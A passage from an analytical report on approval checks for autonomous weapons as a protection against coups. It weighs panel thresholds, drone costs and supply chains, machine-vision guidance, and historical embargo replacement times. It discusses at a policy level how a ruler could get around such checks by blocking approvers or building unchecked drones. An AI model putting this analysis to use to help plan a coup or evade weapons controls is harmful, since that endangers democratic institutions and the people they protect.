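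The check also moves Singh's coordination game from thousands of soldiers to a few approvers. Each must decide whether to authorise force against a ruler who may be about to win, without knowing whether the others will. Capozza expects people in that position to side early with whoever they think will win, because the winners purge the losers. The ruler knows who the approvers are and needs to frighten only a few people.

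### Letting the defenders fire

The obvious remedy is to let the weapons act with fewer than all the approvers. Suppose that *n* people can approve and a weapon needs consent from *m* of them. A ruler who wants to fire the weapon must control *m* approvers. A ruler who wants to keep it idle must leave fewer than *m* free to consent, so he has to control *n* − *m* + 1. For five approvers the numbers are:

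| Consents needed, out of five | Approvers he must control to fire | Approvers he must control to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

On a panel of *n* members, the number of approvers a ruler needs to fire the weapons and the number he needs to block their use always add up to *n* + 1. Requiring one more consent therefore makes it harder for him to fire but easier to block. A unanimity rule protects best against a ruler who wants to use the existing weapons, but it protects worst against one who has built his own and wants the others to stay idle. If the ruler sits on the panel, he already has one of the approvers he needs in either case.

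Blocking is also easier than it looks from the table. The ruler can fire only if approvers actively consent, under threat if necessary, but he can block just by preventing them from approving until the coup is over, whether by arresting them, cutting their communications or keeping them talking. Naming deputies in other cities would make blocking harder, but every deputy is another person who could misuse the power to approve.

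A larger panel makes it harder for the ruler either to fire or to block firing. With nine approvers and a threshold of five, the ruler has to control five people to do either. But the army then needs approval from five people before it can shoot back, in a foreign war as well as in a coup. Commanders already object to approval checks because they take time, and they would object more strongly to this one.

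Designers could instead set different thresholds for different uses. An attack abroad might need the ruler and three others, while defending the legislature and the courts might need any three approvers, whether or not he agreed, so that he could not block the defence alone. But three approvers could then stage a coup and call it a defence. The lower threshold would be safer if it applied only to a narrow set of actions, such as disabling other machines inside a fixed area, and never to attacks on people. That restriction would weaken the defenders if the ruler's force included loyal human guards.

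A defensive exception lets a weapon respond to an attack without approval. If the exception covers only attacks on the weapon itself, the ruler's forces can drive past the army's weapons to the legislature without attacking them. If it covers buildings, the weapons around those buildings become a small unchecked force, controlled by whoever can edit the list of protected sites. A ruler could add his palace to the list or stage an incident that sets the weapons off. His own drones would also carry the state's markings, and he could describe them as extra security, so the defending software would have to recognise a coup before any shooting started.

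The state could also keep some human soldiers near the capital under commanders who do not depend on the panel. De Bruin found that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, which supports this option. The force would be expensive, and it would need weapons that could stop the ruler's drones. But the ruler could not disarm these soldiers by withholding a code, and they would bring back the human reluctance that protected governments before automation.

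The other design in Forethought's report, in which junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons, also avoids the single veto. Any officer could order her group to defend the legislature, so the ruler would have to stop dozens of officers. But each officer would also have a small armed force that obeys only her. If ten soldiers could start a successful coup in Ghana, some of those groups might be enough for an officer who wanted power herself.

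## What commercial and open-source drone parts make cheap

If a few hundred unchecked machines can be enough while the army's own weapons wait for approval, it matters how hard those machines are to get. In *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (2024), Paul O'Neill and two colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, sorted autonomous weapons into three types. Homemade weapons, which they call "minimum viable products", use commercial parts and widely available software. Military off-the-shelf weapons are ready-made systems that anyone with enough money can buy from an arms maker. "Boutique" weapons cost billions of dollars to develop, and only a few rich states are working on them. They expect homemade weapons to spread most easily and boutique weapons to spread least, but they think each homemade weapon is fragile.

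Most of the public evidence about cheap weapons comes from Ukraine and concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small aircraft with several rotors that a pilot steers into a target while watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. The pilot picks the target, so an FPV drone is not an autonomous weapon, but it is the obvious starting point for building a cheap one.

### Prices and output

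Tollast's *Drones* (2025), another RUSI paper, reports that some of the small drones used in Ukraine cost only several hundred dollars. Ukraine's purchasing plan for 2025 is roughly consistent with that price. Novyny.LIVE's *110 миллиардов на дроны* reports that the defence ministry planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones and to spend more than 110 billion hryvnia on drones of all kinds. Dividing the total budget by the number of FPV drones gives about 24,000 hryvnia, a little under $600. The average FPV drone probably cost less, because the budget also had to pay for larger types. Russia buys many of the same Chinese parts, so its small drones probably cost about as much.

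American drones cost roughly ten times more. The US Army's 2026 budget request includes packs of six small drones with a controller and goggles, which Tollast puts at several thousand dollars a drone. Forsal.pl's *Zbudują 7 mln dronów w rok. Ukraina rzuca wyzwanie Amerykanom* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes a Pentagon programme to buy just under 200,000 similar drones by February 2027 for $1.1 billion, or about $5,500 each if all the money goes on drones. American makers produce far fewer drones and have to avoid Chinese parts, and Tollast found that some substitutes cost up to ten times as much.

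Two thousand drones would cost about $1 million at Ukrainian prices and $11 million at American ones, and a head of state could easily afford either. Cost alone therefore does little to stop a ruler from building small drones without an approval check.

A RUSI commentary estimates that Ukraine made between 3,000 and 5,000 drones in 2022 and more than 2.2 million in 2024. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* put the 2025 figure at about 4 million and expect 5 to 6 million in 2026. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, gave a higher number for 2026, telling an interviewer that the country would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

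Some of the highest figures describe what factories could make with enough funding. Ukraine's security council, for example, was describing capacity when it gave the figure in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). Deliveries are a better guide to actual output. In October 2026 the defence ministry said it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

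Russian output is much less certain. TechRadar gives a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, which looks low. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues, who studied drone parts for the Ukrainian research centre Snake Island Institute and the industry group IRON, cite a Ukrainian goal of 400,000 drones a month, the number a minister had said Ukraine needed to compete with Russia. Dagens' *A fix to manpower needs?* (2026) relays a claim that Ukraine was using only about 30 per cent more strike drones than Russia in April 2026. Both statements are hard to reconcile with a Russian industry a third the size of Ukraine's.

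Even the low estimates of drone production far exceed what a ruler would need for a small force. Savchii and colleagues say Ukraine made more than 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, so a thousand drones would have been less than 0.5% of a month's production.

### The parts of a drone force

A drone force includes much more than aircraft. The table below covers the parts a factory can buy, and its last column gives the share that Ukrainian firms supply. Most of these figures come from Militarnyi's report on the Snake Island study. The shares are rough because they rely on what manufacturers said about their own output and market.

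| Layer | Can a state buy it openly? | Main makers | Share made in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Yes | Many small firms | About 85% |
| Motors | Yes, though China dominates the magnets | Chinese firms | Up to 25% |
| Batteries | Yes | Chinese firms | Mostly imported |
| Cameras and heat sensors | Yes, though China restricts a metal that heat sensors need | Chinese firms | Heat sensors up to 25%, daytime cameras almost none |
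| Flight computer | Yes | Chinese firms | Up to 25% |
| Radio links | Yes, for ordinary ones | Ukrainian and Chinese firms | 50–70%, but almost no digital video links |
| Guidance software | Partly, since much of the underlying code is free | Volunteers, universities and companies | Ukrainian firms adapt public models |

Hobby shops sell drone parts but not explosives. A ruler's state already has stocks of munitions, but any officer who guards them and can refuse to release them is a possible veto holder. Published drone prices may also leave out the warhead. Tollast's description of the US Army packs mentions goggles and a controller but no munitions, so an armed drone could cost noticeably more than the figures above.

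Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's drone programme, told Reuters that going from zero to 200,000 drones is much harder than expanding production once factories and supplies are in place. Tollast found that three leading American makers were together producing about 48,000 small drones a year in mid-2025. Ukraine has more than 160 companies making FPV drones. A ruler with an industry like Ukraine's could skip the hardest stage. A ruler with no factories could still import a few thousand finished drones, if someone would sell them.

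Drones also need maintenance and trained pilots. Ukrainian units have their own workshops, which Savchii and colleagues say change radios and controllers every week to keep up with Russian jamming. A British Army expert told Tollast that FPV drones can have high accident and failure rates because they take so much training to fly, so an army can field fewer than it buys. The British Army received 3,000 FPV drones in August 2025, which would have lasted only several days at the rate Ukraine loses them.

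### Open-source autopilots

An autopilot is the program that keeps a drone level and flies it along a route. The best-known open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, are free, and anyone can read, copy and change their code. Volunteers and companies maintain them for uses such as surveying and hobby flying. Neither program selects targets, so a drone running one of them is not yet an autonomous weapon.

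An approval check would most naturally sit in a drone's flight computer or its software. A drone built from commercial parts and a public autopilot has no such check, so the ruler's engineers would have nothing to remove, and a government that wanted one would have to pay someone to add it. If the autopilot's volunteer developers added a check to the public version, anyone could delete it from their own copy.

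Object-recognition software is also easy to get. O'Neill and his co-authors describe hobbyists who built cat flaps that lock when a camera sees the cat bringing home prey, including one who learned to code just for the project. They infer that motivated fighters could adapt similar programs where there are few kinds of target and the surroundings stay the same. They add that programmers are far more common than nuclear scientists, and that building a nuclear weapon is a much harder engineering problem.

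### Machine vision in combat

Machine-vision guidance lets a drone follow an object on camera without a pilot steering the drone. In Ukraine the pilot usually flies to the area and chooses the target, and the software takes over for the last stretch. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts this stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres and says developers made the software by retraining publicly available AI models on combat data.

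The best-known figures come from a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises the report as finding that 10 to 20 per cent of FPV drones hit their targets without the guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it, so one or two drones are often enough where eight or nine were needed. One Ukrainian company mass-produces a guidance module for $50 to $100.

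With a $500 drone and a hit rate of 10 to 20 per cent, each hit costs $2,500 to $5,000. Adding a $100 module that raises the hit rate to 70 or 80 per cent cuts that to about $750 to $860.

Bondar's figures come from dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have reason to overstate how well their products work. The figure for unguided drones fits a separate count. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine confirmed 819,737 drone hits on video in 2025, about one for every five drones the country made that year. The match is loose, since some drones drop bombs and return to strike again, and others never see combat. The figure for guided drones has no such check, and it may fall as Russian troops learn to hide from the software.

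Few Ukrainian drones had AI guidance at first. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of about 2 million it produced. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, but this estimate doesn't show how many it received.

None of these drones can find its own targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration, and human oversight as critical when troops decide whether to engage. A ruler who bought these drones would still need pilots, who could refuse to attack the legislature just as soldiers can.

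The ruler would still need pilots, but guidance would let him use fewer of them. To hit 100 targets, pilots would have to fly 500 to 1,000 drones without guidance, but only about 130 or 140 with it. Euromaidan Press says operators of the new drones need only 30 minutes' training, so the ruler could choose pilots for loyalty rather than skill. The reluctance of a large army is a strong protection partly because plotters cannot hand-pick everyone in it. Sixty pilots chosen for loyalty would offer much less protection, although the ruler would still have to find them and trust them not to talk.

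Drones that choose their own targets would be much harder to use in a coup than at the front. O'Neill and his co-authors discuss a Ukrainian program from the company Saker that spots armoured vehicles. It only has to recognise a tank, not tell whose it is, because the operator flies the drone to where the enemy is. In a coup, both sides would drive the same vehicles and wear the same uniforms, often on the same street. A ruler who used such drones in his own capital could easily kill his own supporters.

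### What remains hard

Jamming is the main problem for cheap drones that depend on radio. The RUSI team notes that jamming the satellite signal or the pilot's link can destroy large numbers of them quickly. Drones can avoid this by using guidance that works without a link, or by unwinding a fibre-optic cable behind them. Guidance without a link also limits what an approval check can do, because approval has to be given before the drone stops receiving signals and can't be withdrawn afterwards. A defence ministry could therefore have a genuine reason to leave out a late check, since the enemy jams the signal it relies on.

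A stock of drones also becomes less effective quickly as opponents adapt. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* (2026) describes a long and steep fall in the effectiveness of one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, followed by signs of a recovery. A ruler who ordered 2,000 drones and kept them for two years might find that his own army's jammers could now defeat them. The drones would work better against police officers and bodyguards, who seldom carry jammers.

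The guidance software can also fail without warning in a new place. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Software trained on Russian armour in Ukrainian fields would need new data and new tests before anyone could rely on it in a city. O'Neill and his co-authors doubt that small states could gather enough training data except for very limited tasks, and point out that smoke and camouflage can defeat cameras.

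Coordinating many drones is harder still. Swarms rely on AI to divide tasks and pass information between aircraft, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group. Each drone also has to avoid the others. The RUSI paper describes Chinese and Emirati swarms in which a human apparently selects the targets and the drones then work out how to attack them. Sending many drones at once can sometimes work without this coordination. Islamic State reputedly halted an Iraqi operation in December 2016 by sending 70 armed drones at almost the same time.

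Drones are also bad at holding places. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, wrote in late 2025 that the fighting around Pokrovsk showed drones cannot replace a soldier who holds ground. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had for the first time captured a Russian position with only drones and ground robots, and that the Russians there had surrendered. Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of that year. The Decoder cautions that "unmanned" does not mean autonomous, since soldiers steered the ground robots remotely in a comparable operation in December 2024. A ruler could perhaps take a parliament building this way, but he would again need operators, and he would also need ground robots, which are much less common than FPV drones.

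### Chinese parts and foreign chips

China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for multirotor drones, counting finished aircraft and parts. Tollast describes several times it has used that position. In December 2024 it withheld batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker. It has also limited or closely examined Ukraine's purchases of the permanent magnets used in motors, restricted exports of germanium for heat sensors, and steered production towards Russia and away from Ukraine.

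Ukraine reacted by making more at home. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026) said that 99 per cent of Ukraine's drones once arrived complete from China, and that Ukraine now assembles 99 per cent itself. But Savchii and colleagues found that most Ukrainian systems still consist mainly of imported parts, and that even parts made in Ukraine often use imported materials. By June 2026 the Chinese share was as high as 40 per cent at some companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026), whose sources worried more about steady supply than about finding parts. Mezha reports that Ukraine also switched because Chinese deliveries were sometimes late or not good enough for combat.

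The United States began by banning Chinese parts from its military drones. A 2020 defence law excluded flight controllers, radios and cameras, and guidelines that the Pentagon updated in July 2026 also rule out motors and battery packs. Metz admitted that the "vast majority" of the drones the country had bought earlier probably had Chinese motors. Future Pentagon orders will require production in the United States, so Ukrainian companies are forming joint ventures with American ones.

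Western sanctions were meant to deny Russia the microelectronics that the RUSI team says its advanced weapons depended on. Russia turned to China for parts. Ukrainian military intelligence examined drone wreckage and found that Chinese firms had made 60 to 65 per cent of the components, Kohanets reports in *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report*. American and Swiss parts still came second and third, so the sanctions had not kept them out. Analysts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production* think Russia only assembles many of the drones it claims to produce.

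In each country the restrictions raised costs or caused delays, but drone production still grew. They would probably matter less to a ruler who wants a few thousand drones, because he can pay American prices and needs only a tiny share of the parts on the market. Exporters also apply restrictions by country. A motor manufacturer cannot tell whether the finished drone will need approval before it attacks, so today's controls on parts affect weapons both with and without approval checks.

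### Which replacements a ruler could get

A ruler almost anywhere can obtain small drones that people fly, because they are cheap, many countries make them, and their parts have civilian uses. Small drones that select their own targets, which he needs if he wants to do without willing pilots, are harder to obtain. Simple versions are possible in narrow settings, but there is no documented example from the war in Ukraine of one that could tell friend from enemy in a city. That may change quickly, since engineers on both sides are working on guidance.

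A ruler who buys off-the-shelf weapons depends on what the seller offers. The Israeli manufacturer of the Harpy, a munition that searches for radars and attacks them, has sold it to Azerbaijan, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Some later Israeli systems require a human to approve each attack, which is similar to an approval check. O'Neill and his co-authors think a skilled attacker might override the human step, or someone might build a replica without it. They add that neither would be easy, and that replicas would probably be cruder and easier to counter. This is a milder form of the omission argument, because the ruler gets a worse replacement. A worse weapon might still be good enough if his opponents are police officers and the better weapons are locked.

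Escaping the checks by building new weapons is hardest with heavy systems. O'Neill and his co-authors say autonomous ground vehicles are harder to develop than autonomous aircraft or boats, partly because shell fragments easily damage their cameras and they have no crew to take over. Autonomous combat aircraft that fly alongside piloted ones need stealthy airframes, networks of sensors and long trials. In 2024 the team expected acceptable versions to take about another decade to develop and spread, unless a major war sped up the work. A ruler who wanted such machines without the checks would usually have to go to the same few companies that build them with the checks. Those companies employ thousands of people over many years, any of whom might object, and their foreign suppliers and governments could object too.

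## How long states took to replace weapons that suppliers cut off

No ruler is publicly known to have built autonomous weapons to escape an approval check, so nobody has directly measured how long that takes. The closest evidence comes from arms embargoes, which force a state to find another seller, build a replacement or do without. A ruler whose suppliers put an approval check in everything they sell has much the same choices.

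Replacement time can be counted from the day the supplier stopped selling or from the day work on the substitute began. The omission argument depends on build time, which runs from the decision to build, so the second count is the closer measure. But governments seldom publish the date of that decision, and some began work long before an embargo they expected. Counting from the cut-off can make a state that prepared for ten years look very fast.

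### Israel after the French embargo

In April 1966 Israel ordered 50 Mirage 5 fighters from the French manufacturer Dassault. President de Gaulle imposed an arms embargo on 3 June 1967, just before the Six-Day War, and France made it total in December 1968 after an Israeli raid on Beirut airport, according to JTA's *France Resumes Arms Sales to Israel for First Time*. Dassault Aviation's history *Mirage 5* dates the embargo to January 1969. The 50 aircraft went to the French air force.

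Israel's state aircraft company built two replacements. The Nesher was a close copy of the Mirage 5, and the Kfir combined a Mirage airframe with an American engine. *Independence or Dependence?*, Mangasarian's doctoral thesis on the arms industries of Israel, South Africa and Yugoslavia, dates the first Nesher unit to 1972 and the delivery of the air force's first two Kfirs to 1975. Counting from June 1967, the replacements took five and eight years.

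Sources disagree about how Israel learned to build the Nesher. Mangasarian writes that the company illegally acquired the manufacturing plans for the Mirage and its engine in 1969. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Lion That Never Roared* describes licensed Dassault blueprints, tools and jigs. The National Interest's *Kfir* credits both theft by Israeli agents and "unofficial French cooperation", and puts the Nesher's first flight in 1969. If that date is right, stolen plans are very unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a factory needs more than a few months to turn drawings into a flying fighter.

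Israel also had experience to build on, since its aircraft company, founded in 1953, had already built a French training jet under licence and its air force flew an earlier Mirage. Even so, the Kfir depended partly on the United States. Israel made its engine under an American licence, using American parts for 40 per cent of it, and Washington could veto any export of the aircraft.

Two other refusals took longer to overcome. In 1966 Britain agreed to develop its Chieftain tank jointly with Israel and let Israel produce it, but cancelled the deal in 1969. Israel began research on its own tank, the Merkava, after the 1973 war, and the first ones reached the army in 1979 with American engines. The United States also refused to sell Israel the Pershing 1A missile after the 1973 war. Israel test-fired its first upgraded Jericho 2 missile in 1987. Iran had contributed $260 million in oil to the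 project before its revolution, and according to some reports, the missile used illegally obtained American fuel compounds and guidance parts.

Israel then tried to design its own fighter. Ovadia Harari, who led the small team that started on an early concept in 1974, recalled to Smithsonian Magazine, "We didn't have the knowledge." The later Lavi fighter reached test flights before the government cancelled it in September 1987, and its manufacturer's workforce fell from 22,500 to 16,000. Mangasarian concludes that after 30 years and billions of dollars, all three countries he studied still imported most of the same kinds of major weapons as before.

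### South Africa's early start

The UN Security Council urged states to stop selling arms to South Africa in 1963 and made the ban mandatory in 1977. South Africans had prepared for the ban. The CIA's *South Africa's Defense Industry* (1989), a declassified research paper, reports that private South African companies obtained at least 127 licences from Western firms to make military equipment in 1961 alone. Another declassified paper, the CIA's *South Africa* (1990), estimates that when the mandatory embargo began, the armed forces had 10 to 15 years to develop new weapons before their existing ones became obsolete. Their last big foreign purchase, a $480 million package that included French Mirage fighters for local assembly, dated from 1971 and was complete by 1977.

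For some weapons, the embargo caused no gap in supply. South Africa had been making the Impala, an Italian jet for training and light attack, under licence since 1964. The supplier could not take back a factory that was already running, so South Africa kept making the jet until 1986.

Simple new weapons took a few years. South Africa began work on the Valkiri, a vehicle-mounted rocket launcher, in 1977 and started production in 1981. Its navy introduced an anti-ship missile in 1980 and claimed that South Africans had designed it, though the CIA identified it as a copy of an Israeli missile. The G-5, a towed howitzer, entered service in 1983 after seven years of work. The CIA rated it among the best howitzers in the world, but its design came from a Canadian company.

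Aircraft were much harder to replace. The Cheetah, in production from 1986, was a French Mirage III that South African engineers had rebuilt with new wings and electronics. Its engine produced 50 to 60 percent of the thrust of the engine in the Soviet-made MiG-23s that Angolan and Cuban pilots flew, so the air force kept the Cheetah out of the fighting in Angola. Work on an attack helicopter, the Rooivalk, began in 1981. When it appeared in January 1990, the air force said it would test the helicopter but not put it into production. About a dozen entered service after the embargo had ended.

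The two CIA papers, dated ten months apart, reach different conclusions about South Africa's next weapons. The 1989 paper concluded that South Africa was highly unlikely to make the jets and missiles it needed without reliable foreign supplies of key parts. The 1990 paper drew on more information about foreign help and forecast a new generation of weapons within the decade, including a fighter, a tank and, by 1995, ballistic missiles with a range of more than 500 kilometres. South Africa never fielded any of these, so the 1989 paper looks like the better forecast, although peace in the region and shrinking defence budgets were also major reasons the weapons never entered service.

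Mangasarian is even harsher, writing that South Africa failed to build a single major weapon system during the Cold War. The howitzers don't contradict this, because he means fighters, ships and tanks and sets a high bar for counting a weapon as home-made. That bar makes sense for states that wanted to be safe from future embargoes. A ruler who wants a force without approval checks can set a much lower bar, because foreign parts matter to him only if the supplier can stop deliveries or insist on the checks.

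### Comparing the cases

The table measures the time from the cut-off to the first sign that a substitute worked, which may be a delivery, the start of production or, for the Jericho 2, a test flight.

| Cut-off | What it denied | First working substitute | Years | What was still foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France to Israel, 1967 | 50 Mirage 5 fighters | Nesher, 1972 | 5 | French plans, and perhaps French tools and help |
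| France to Israel, 1967 | 50 Mirage 5 fighters | Kfir, 1975 | 8 | American engine design and 40% of engine parts |
| Britain to Israel, 1969 | Chieftain tanks | Merkava, 1979 | 10 | American engine |
| United States to Israel, after the 1973 war | Pershing 1A missiles | Jericho 2, 1987 | About 13 | Iranian money and, reportedly, American parts |
| UN to South Africa, 1977 | Anti-ship missiles | Copy of an Israeli missile, 1980 | 3 | Israeli design |
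| UN to South Africa, 1977 | Artillery | G-5 howitzer, 1983 | 6 | Canadian design |
| UN to South Africa, 1977 | Fighters | Cheetah, 1986 | 9 | French airframe and foreign technical help |
| UN to South Africa, 1977 | Attack helicopters | Prototype only by 1990 | More than 12 | French-designed test aircraft and many parts |
| UN to South Africa, 1977 | A new fighter design | None | No end date | The engine would have been French-designed |

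The seven substitutes that worked took a median of eight years. Including the two projects that had produced nothing usable by 1990 raises the median to nine. A mean can't be calculated with those two included, because they have no completion time. Counting only the weapons that entered service therefore underestimates how long a state should expect to wait and leaves out the chance that a project never produces a usable weapon.

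The historical record is also biased in the other direction, toward long delays. Historians write more about fighters and missiles than about rifles, and they have little to describe when a factory carries on as before. Adding the Impala, the Valkiri and Israel's first Jericho missile brings the median down to about seven years. French engineers had begun developing the Jericho in 1963, and Israel reportedly started producing it domestically after the 1967 embargo. Because the cases are few and were chosen for how well sources document them, the range, from almost no delay to more than a decade, is more informative than the median.

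Many embargoed states never had to build anything. Klomp (2025), in *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?*, pooled more than 150 estimates from earlier studies and found only a weak, though statistically significant, reduction in arms transfers to the target. States that could easily buy elsewhere had little reason to start a programme, so this table covers states that found buying difficult. It therefore probably overstates how long embargoed states usually take to replace weapons.

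### What made replacement faster or slower

Preparation saved the most time, especially when the state already had a working production line. South Africa already had an advanced steel industry, explosives plants that had long supplied its mines, and foreign technology and know-how from years of making weapons under licence. Its Kukri air-to-air missile went into production in 1982, five years after the mandatory embargo but 11 years after work on it began. Counting only from the embargo would therefore understate its development time by six years.

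Help from third countries mattered almost as much. According to Mangasarian, Israel was South Africa's most important military supplier after 1977. NZPA-Reuter's *Nations helping S.A. named* reports that a book by Signe Landgren of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute names the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Israel as countries that helped South Africa get around the ban. But the CIA thought Israel was unlikely to sell South Africa its most advanced missile technology, because Israel could then lose access to American technology.

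States also saved time by accepting less capable weapons. Rebuilding old Mirages as Cheetahs was quicker for South Africa than designing a new fighter, and a launcher for unguided rockets has far fewer parts that can fail than a guided missile. South Africa could accept a weaker aircraft because most of its neighbours had even weaker air forces. The Cheetah was adequate against them but not against Cuban pilots, so the time needed to replace a weapon depends partly on the opponent it has to beat.

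Jet engines caused the longest delays. According to the CIA's 1989 paper, only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had produced high-performance ones, while Sweden, Italy and Brazil built combat aircraft around foreign engines. The 1990 paper says South Africa could by then make a French engine by itself, but it was a 1960s design that the country had first built under licence.

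Skilled workers were scarce too, making up only 9 per cent of South Africa's workforce against an average of 33 per cent in other industrialised countries. The CIA attributed part of the shortage to the unequal education of black South Africans. Small orders also kept costs up. The army needed only about 250 new tanks, too few to spread the cost of research and tooling.

Suppliers sometimes change their minds before the substitute is ready. *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*, a 2010 study, describes how Australia spent many years developing its own electronic protection for fighter aircraft after the United States refused to share such equipment. The project had some success, but Australia abandoned it when the United States granted access. France likewise resumed official sales to Israel after 21 years, starting with engines for the Kfir.

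The Australian case suggests that a customer can escape an exporter's approval check without finishing its own unchecked weapon. If the customer's project gets far enough that the exporter expects to lose the sale, the exporter may offer a version without the check. The customer then needs only enough time to make its project a believable alternative.

### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Unlike an embargoed state, Ukraine had the weapons but could not use them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, including 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, according to Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*. Only Russia's President Yeltsin and Marshal Shaposhnikov, the commander of the joint forces, had launch authority.

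The leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to something close to an approval check. They were to decide together on any nuclear use, over a special telephone line that connected them with Shaposhnikov. Kazakhstan's president later told the French foreign minister that Yeltsin had issued a secret decree allowing him to skip the consultation in an emergency. If he was right, Yeltsin escaped this check without altering any weapons, because it relied only on a promise to consult.

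Ukrainian officials wanted a technical veto of their own, which they called a "blocking button". In April 1992, the head of a Kharkiv firm that designed missile guidance systems told them that nobody could add one to the command system without Russia's agreement. Whoever controls a weapon's command system can apparently stop others from adding a check as well as from removing one.

One way for Ukraine to gain independent control was to break the launch codes, which senior Russian officers expected to take six months to a year, according to Time magazine. They were most worried about some 500 air-launched cruise missiles and bombs, which could hit Russia. The officers had a reason to make the threat sound close, since Russia wanted other governments to press Ukraine to give up the weapons. Their estimate would also have been far too short if Soviet locks disabled a weapon when someone tampered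 with it, as later American locks do.

The other route was to start a new nuclear programme. War on the Rocks' *Denuclearization Again?* cites a 1993 study in which Ukrainian scientists concluded that the country could begin making centrifuges and enriching uranium within five to seven years. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer, because the enriched uranium would still have had to be made into warheads.

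If both estimates are roughly right, removing the locks would have been at least five times faster than building replacements. Removing a lock is the faster way to escape a check when the weapon is very hard to make and the lock is weak. For small drones, replacement is faster, and a ruler who can buy thousands of new ones has no reason to spend months breaking into old ones. Strong locks are therefore most useful on the weapons that take longest to replace.

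Breaking the codes would not have given Ukraine a lasting arsenal. President Kravchuk worried that his country depended on Russia to service the warheads and some of the missiles, and according to Russia in Global Affairs, emergency maintenance of warheads had to be done at the factory that made them. A Ukrainian plant had built some of the missiles and maintained others for Russia, and one missile designer suggested trading that work for Russian maintenance of the warheads. Kazakhstan had no missile industry, and Budjeryn (2022) writes in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* that its government could not rely on the loyalty of the mostly Slavic officers who ran the missiles there.

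According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russian military officials also warned that they would treat any attempt to interfere with the command systems of their strategic forces abroad as a direct military threat. A year of work on the locks would have given Russia time to attack, since it knew where the weapons were and had said it might.

Nobody tested these estimates. Sinovets and Budjeryn found little sign that Ukrainian leaders seriously considered keeping the weapons as a deterrent. The leaders wanted security guarantees and payment for the nuclear material. NTI's *Ukraine* records that Ukraine never had operational control and that the weapons went to Russia under a 1994 agreement. The locks may have made that agreement easier to reach, but Ukraine's government was not trying to break them, so the case provides little evidence of how long they would have held.

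### From jets to small drones

Most of the obstacles that delayed Israel and South Africa do not apply to small drones. An FPV drone runs on electric motors and batteries that many companies sell, so its builder does not need a jet engine. Guidance was another barrier in the 1980s. The CIA thought South Africa's electronics industry could not design the components that the country's missiles needed. Ukrainian drone makers can now buy guidance modules cheaply.

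Even then, drones were among the easier weapons to copy. South Africa made its own version of the Scout, an Israeli reconnaissance drone, while it was struggling to find an engine for a fighter. More recently, Turkey developed its own armed drones after the United States refused to sell it any, and became a major exporter of them.

Ukraine's drone industry, which grew several hundredfold between 2022 and 2024, is a better guide to how long small drones take to build than anything in the table. A ruler who wanted a few thousand could build them in months, or get them sooner by buying finished drones. Ukraine had the urgency of a war, foreign money and access to Chinese parts, and a ruler might have none of these. But he would need only about a thousandth as many drones.

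The embargo cases are more relevant to weapons that select their own targets. Software that could tell a president's supporters from his opponents in a city street is more like a 1980s jet engine than an airframe. Few organisations could make it, and a copy of last decade's version might not work. Nobody knows yet whether this software will take years to develop or will arrive with the next generation of public AI models.

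These cases apply fairly well to heavy autonomous weapons, because autonomous combat aircraft still need engines, which few companies make. Israel needed eight years for the Kfir, as long as two full terms for an American president. A ruler who has to develop a new aircraft from nothing will probably leave office before it is finished, unless he has already found a way to stay, though his successors could continue the work.

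### A ruler who faces no embargo

A ruler building weapons without approval checks in his own country would have several advantages over an embargoed state. He could buy parts openly, hire foreign engineers without asking them to break a UN resolution, and use factories that already make the weapons with the checks. South Africa's Impala is the closest parallel to using existing factories, and it suggests that the build time can be close to zero.

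The ruler also has time to build new weapons, because his existing ones still protect the country. South Africa could spend 10 to 15 years developing new weapons while it used its old ones to hold off its neighbours. Similarly, the approvers would presumably let the ruler use his existing weapons against a foreign invader, so the border stays defended while he builds weapons that don't need approval. The main limit on how long he can take is his own time in office.

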